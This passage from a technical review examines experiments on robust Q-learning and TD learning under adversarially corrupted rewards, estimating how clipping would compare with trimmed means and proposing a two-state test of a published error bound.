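These attacks can reverse the ranking of actions. In CliffWalking, if an attack changes 10% of the cliff penalties to +100,000, the mean observed reward for stepping off the cliff is 0.9 · (−100) + 0.1 · 100,000 = 9,910. Vanilla Q-learning would then tend to rank stepping off the cliff above reaching the goal.

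For the same reason, the rewards recorded during training are a misleading measure of success. A learner that steps off the cliff once per episode records about 9,910 on average, while one that follows the best route records −13. In Taxi, if 10% of the drop-off rewards become −1,000,000, a perfect driver records about −100,000 per episode, but one that never delivers the passenger loses only 1 per step. Training rewards also include losses from exploratory moves.

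Maity and Mitra freeze the Q-table at regular intervals and test the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest table value in each state, in an environment with uncorrupted rewards. In Taxi, they run 200 test episodes after every 100 training episodes. In FrozenLake, they compute the greedy policy's exact value and report its largest difference from the optimal values, Q*, over all state-action pairs. By these measures, the robust algorithms stay closer to the optimum than vanilla Q-learning does.

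The FrozenLake measure depends only on how the table ranks the actions, so it differs from the error in the theorems. The learner in FrozenLake also chooses most of its actions from its current table, whereas the theorems assume a fixed behaviour policy. If false rewards make the goal look bad, vanilla Q-learning goes there less often and collects less data about it. Its poor result may therefore reflect missing data as well as biased estimates.

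### Corruption beyond the range of the theorems

The estimator that Maity and Mitra describe has no valid clipping limits when the corruption fraction is above about 4.2%, and the Gymnasium tests use higher fractions. The program must therefore have used a different rule or a lower value of ε, but Maity and Mitra don't say which.

A lower value of ε could plausibly have worked. Suppose the program assumed ε = 0.04, and 30% of the goal rewards in FrozenLake were false. With plenty of data, the estimator would clip almost everything to values near the median. If the genuine rewards were normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 2, it would return about 0.2, which is far from the true mean but still positive, so the goal would remain attractive. Good results at these corruption levels are therefore encouraging for practice but aren't evidence for the theorems.

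The synthetic problems stay within the permitted range of ε, but the published bound gives no useful prediction there either. In the grid world, its corruption term is at least 18,600 with ε = 0.01, a noise variance of 5 and the constant of 100 that Maity and Mitra use in their experiments. That is far larger than the error of a table of zeros, which is at most 33.

Corruption itself should have a tiny effect. If the noise is normal, the trimmed mean at ε = 0.01 would still be off by about 0.018 standard deviations with unlimited data, which shifts the table by only 0.13. At ε = 0.001 the shift would be about 0.02. The effect thus grows about sevenfold when ε grows tenfold, while √ε grows only by a factor of 3.2. Even if the experiments ran long enough to isolate the effect of corruption, this attack would not reveal the √ε penalty, because that penalty requires heavy-tailed rewards and more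 moderate false values.

### Would clipping have been enough?

None of the Q-learning experiments compares the robust algorithms with vanilla Q-learning on clipped rewards, but we can estimate what clipping to a plausible range would do:

- In the grid world, clipping rewards to between −10 and 20 would limit the bias in each mean reward to 0.2 for ε = 0.01. The limiting table would be off by at most about 0.7, instead of 333.
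- In CliffWalking, lowering every positive reward to 0 would give the cliff a mean reward of about −70 even with 30% corruption. The safe route would still be better.
- In Taxi, raising every reward below −10 to −10 would leave a mean drop-off reward of about 11 with 30% corruption, so the driver would still want to complete the trip.
- In FrozenLake, the added noise has a standard deviation of up to 1.7, so the clipping range can't be very narrow. With a range of −5 to 5, the mean reward at the goal would be about 0.4 for ε = 0.1 but −0.2 for ε = 0.2.

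A trimmed mean might therefore have a clear advantage over clipping in FrozenLake, but probably not in CliffWalking or Taxi. Its main theoretical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the reward range, and testing this would require an experiment with genuine rewards that clipping would distort.

### Simulations of TD learning

Maity and Mitra test policy evaluation on a process with 100 states, 10 features, γ = 0.5 and mean rewards between 0 and 5. They average each result over ten runs. The adversary adds 100/ε to each reward it corrupts, so the mean reward rises by 100 regardless of ε. This would add 200 to the value of every state, although no true value exceeds 10.

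In the test of vanilla TD, ε is 0.001 and each false reward is about 100,000. With a constant step size of 0.1, the error oscillates widely, because a single false reward can move the weight vector by up to 10,000. With a step size of 1/t, the oscillations die out, but TD settles far from θ*, as the theory predicts.

Robust-TD settles near θ* for each corruption fraction ε that Maity and Mitra test. They conclude that the size of the false rewards doesn't affect Robust-TD's error. The theory supports this, but the experiments change the size only together with ε, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

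A second test fixes ε at 0.01 and uses noise variances of 1, 2.5 and 5. The error grows with the variance. But with a constant step size, ordinary noise also leaves an error that doesn't vanish, so this result doesn't measure the corruption term. An ε of 0.01 is about twice the maximum the convergence proof allows.

### Simulated robots

Older experiments with neural networks use tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the learner controls the joints of a robot. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that a neural version of their filtered policy gradient method performed strongly on these tasks under corruption. Their guarantee assumes that action values are linear in known features, so it doesn't cover the neural version.

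In 2023, Ye and colleagues tested their weighting method on fixed datasets from three simulated robots. They trained ten neural networks to estimate action values and gave less weight to samples for which their estimates differed more. This version, called UWMSG, is the same as an existing method, MSG, except for the weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of weighting.

The experiments used four attacks, each on a random selection of samples. One replaced rewards with random numbers, and another replaced them with negative multiples of the true reward. The other two changed the next state, one at random and one towards states that a previously trained network rated as poor. The table averages the reported returns over the four attacks, with ten runs per attack.

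| Robot | UWMSG | MSG | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,471 | 1,177 | 195% |
| Walker2d | 1,712 | 943 | 81% |
| Hopper | 1,455 | 1,130 | 29% |

Weighting improved the average return in all twelve combinations of robot and attack. Ye and colleagues report an overall improvement of 104%, but about two thirds of this comes from HalfCheetah, which has the highest returns. Some results also vary widely between runs. When next states are randomly changed, UWMSG's return on HalfCheetah has a mean of 1,425 and a standard deviation of 1,660.

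Weighting isn't always necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced HalfCheetah rewards with random numbers, SAC-N, a method without weights, had a mean return of 7,358, compared with 7,300 for UWMSG. UWMSG also has an extra setting, whose value they chose from five options for each task, and this gives UWMSG an advantage over MSG. The comparison doesn't vary the dataset size, so it can't show how quickly the error shrinks with more data.

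### A direct test of the two-term bound

A direct test would have to separate the error that shrinks as T grows from the error that remains. This requires separate runs for each value of T, rather than a single learning curve, because the step size depends on T.

The problem should also be small, because Robust Async-Q makes no real update until its burn-in ends. With δ = 0.01, the burn-in formula gives about 340,000 steps in the grid world and 8.4 million in the largest synthetic problem.

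A problem with two states and one action would be enough. At each step, the process moves to each state with probability 1/2. The ordinary mean reward is 10 in one state and 0 in the other, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and γ is 0.9. The random transitions create enough noise to make the clean-data rate visible. The experiment adds the earlier worlds A and B to this problem. In both worlds, an extra reward of 1/√ε occurs with probability ε, and it is false in world A and genuine in world B.

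Suitable corruption fractions ε would be 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0016 and 0.0064. The entries of Q* then differ between the two worlds by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, doubling each time ε quadruples. Runs could last from 100,000 to 10 million steps. Vanilla Q-learning in world B would provide the clean-data comparison.

If the bound describes the algorithm's behaviour, the robust method's error in world B should at first fall about as fast as vanilla Q-learning's, like 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. It should then level off at a value that roughly doubles when ε quadruples. As before, most of the robust method's lasting error should appear in world B, so an experiment with only world A would miss most of it.

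Vanilla Q-learning would converge to the right answer in world B and, from the same data, to the wrong answer in world A. For ε = 0.0001, its error in world A would be 0.1, about the same as the robust method's error in world B. The robust method would show its advantage only once the adversary used larger false rewards, so the experiment should also repeat world A with reward increases 10 and 100 times as large. The vanilla error would then grow to 1 and 10, while the robust error should hardly change.
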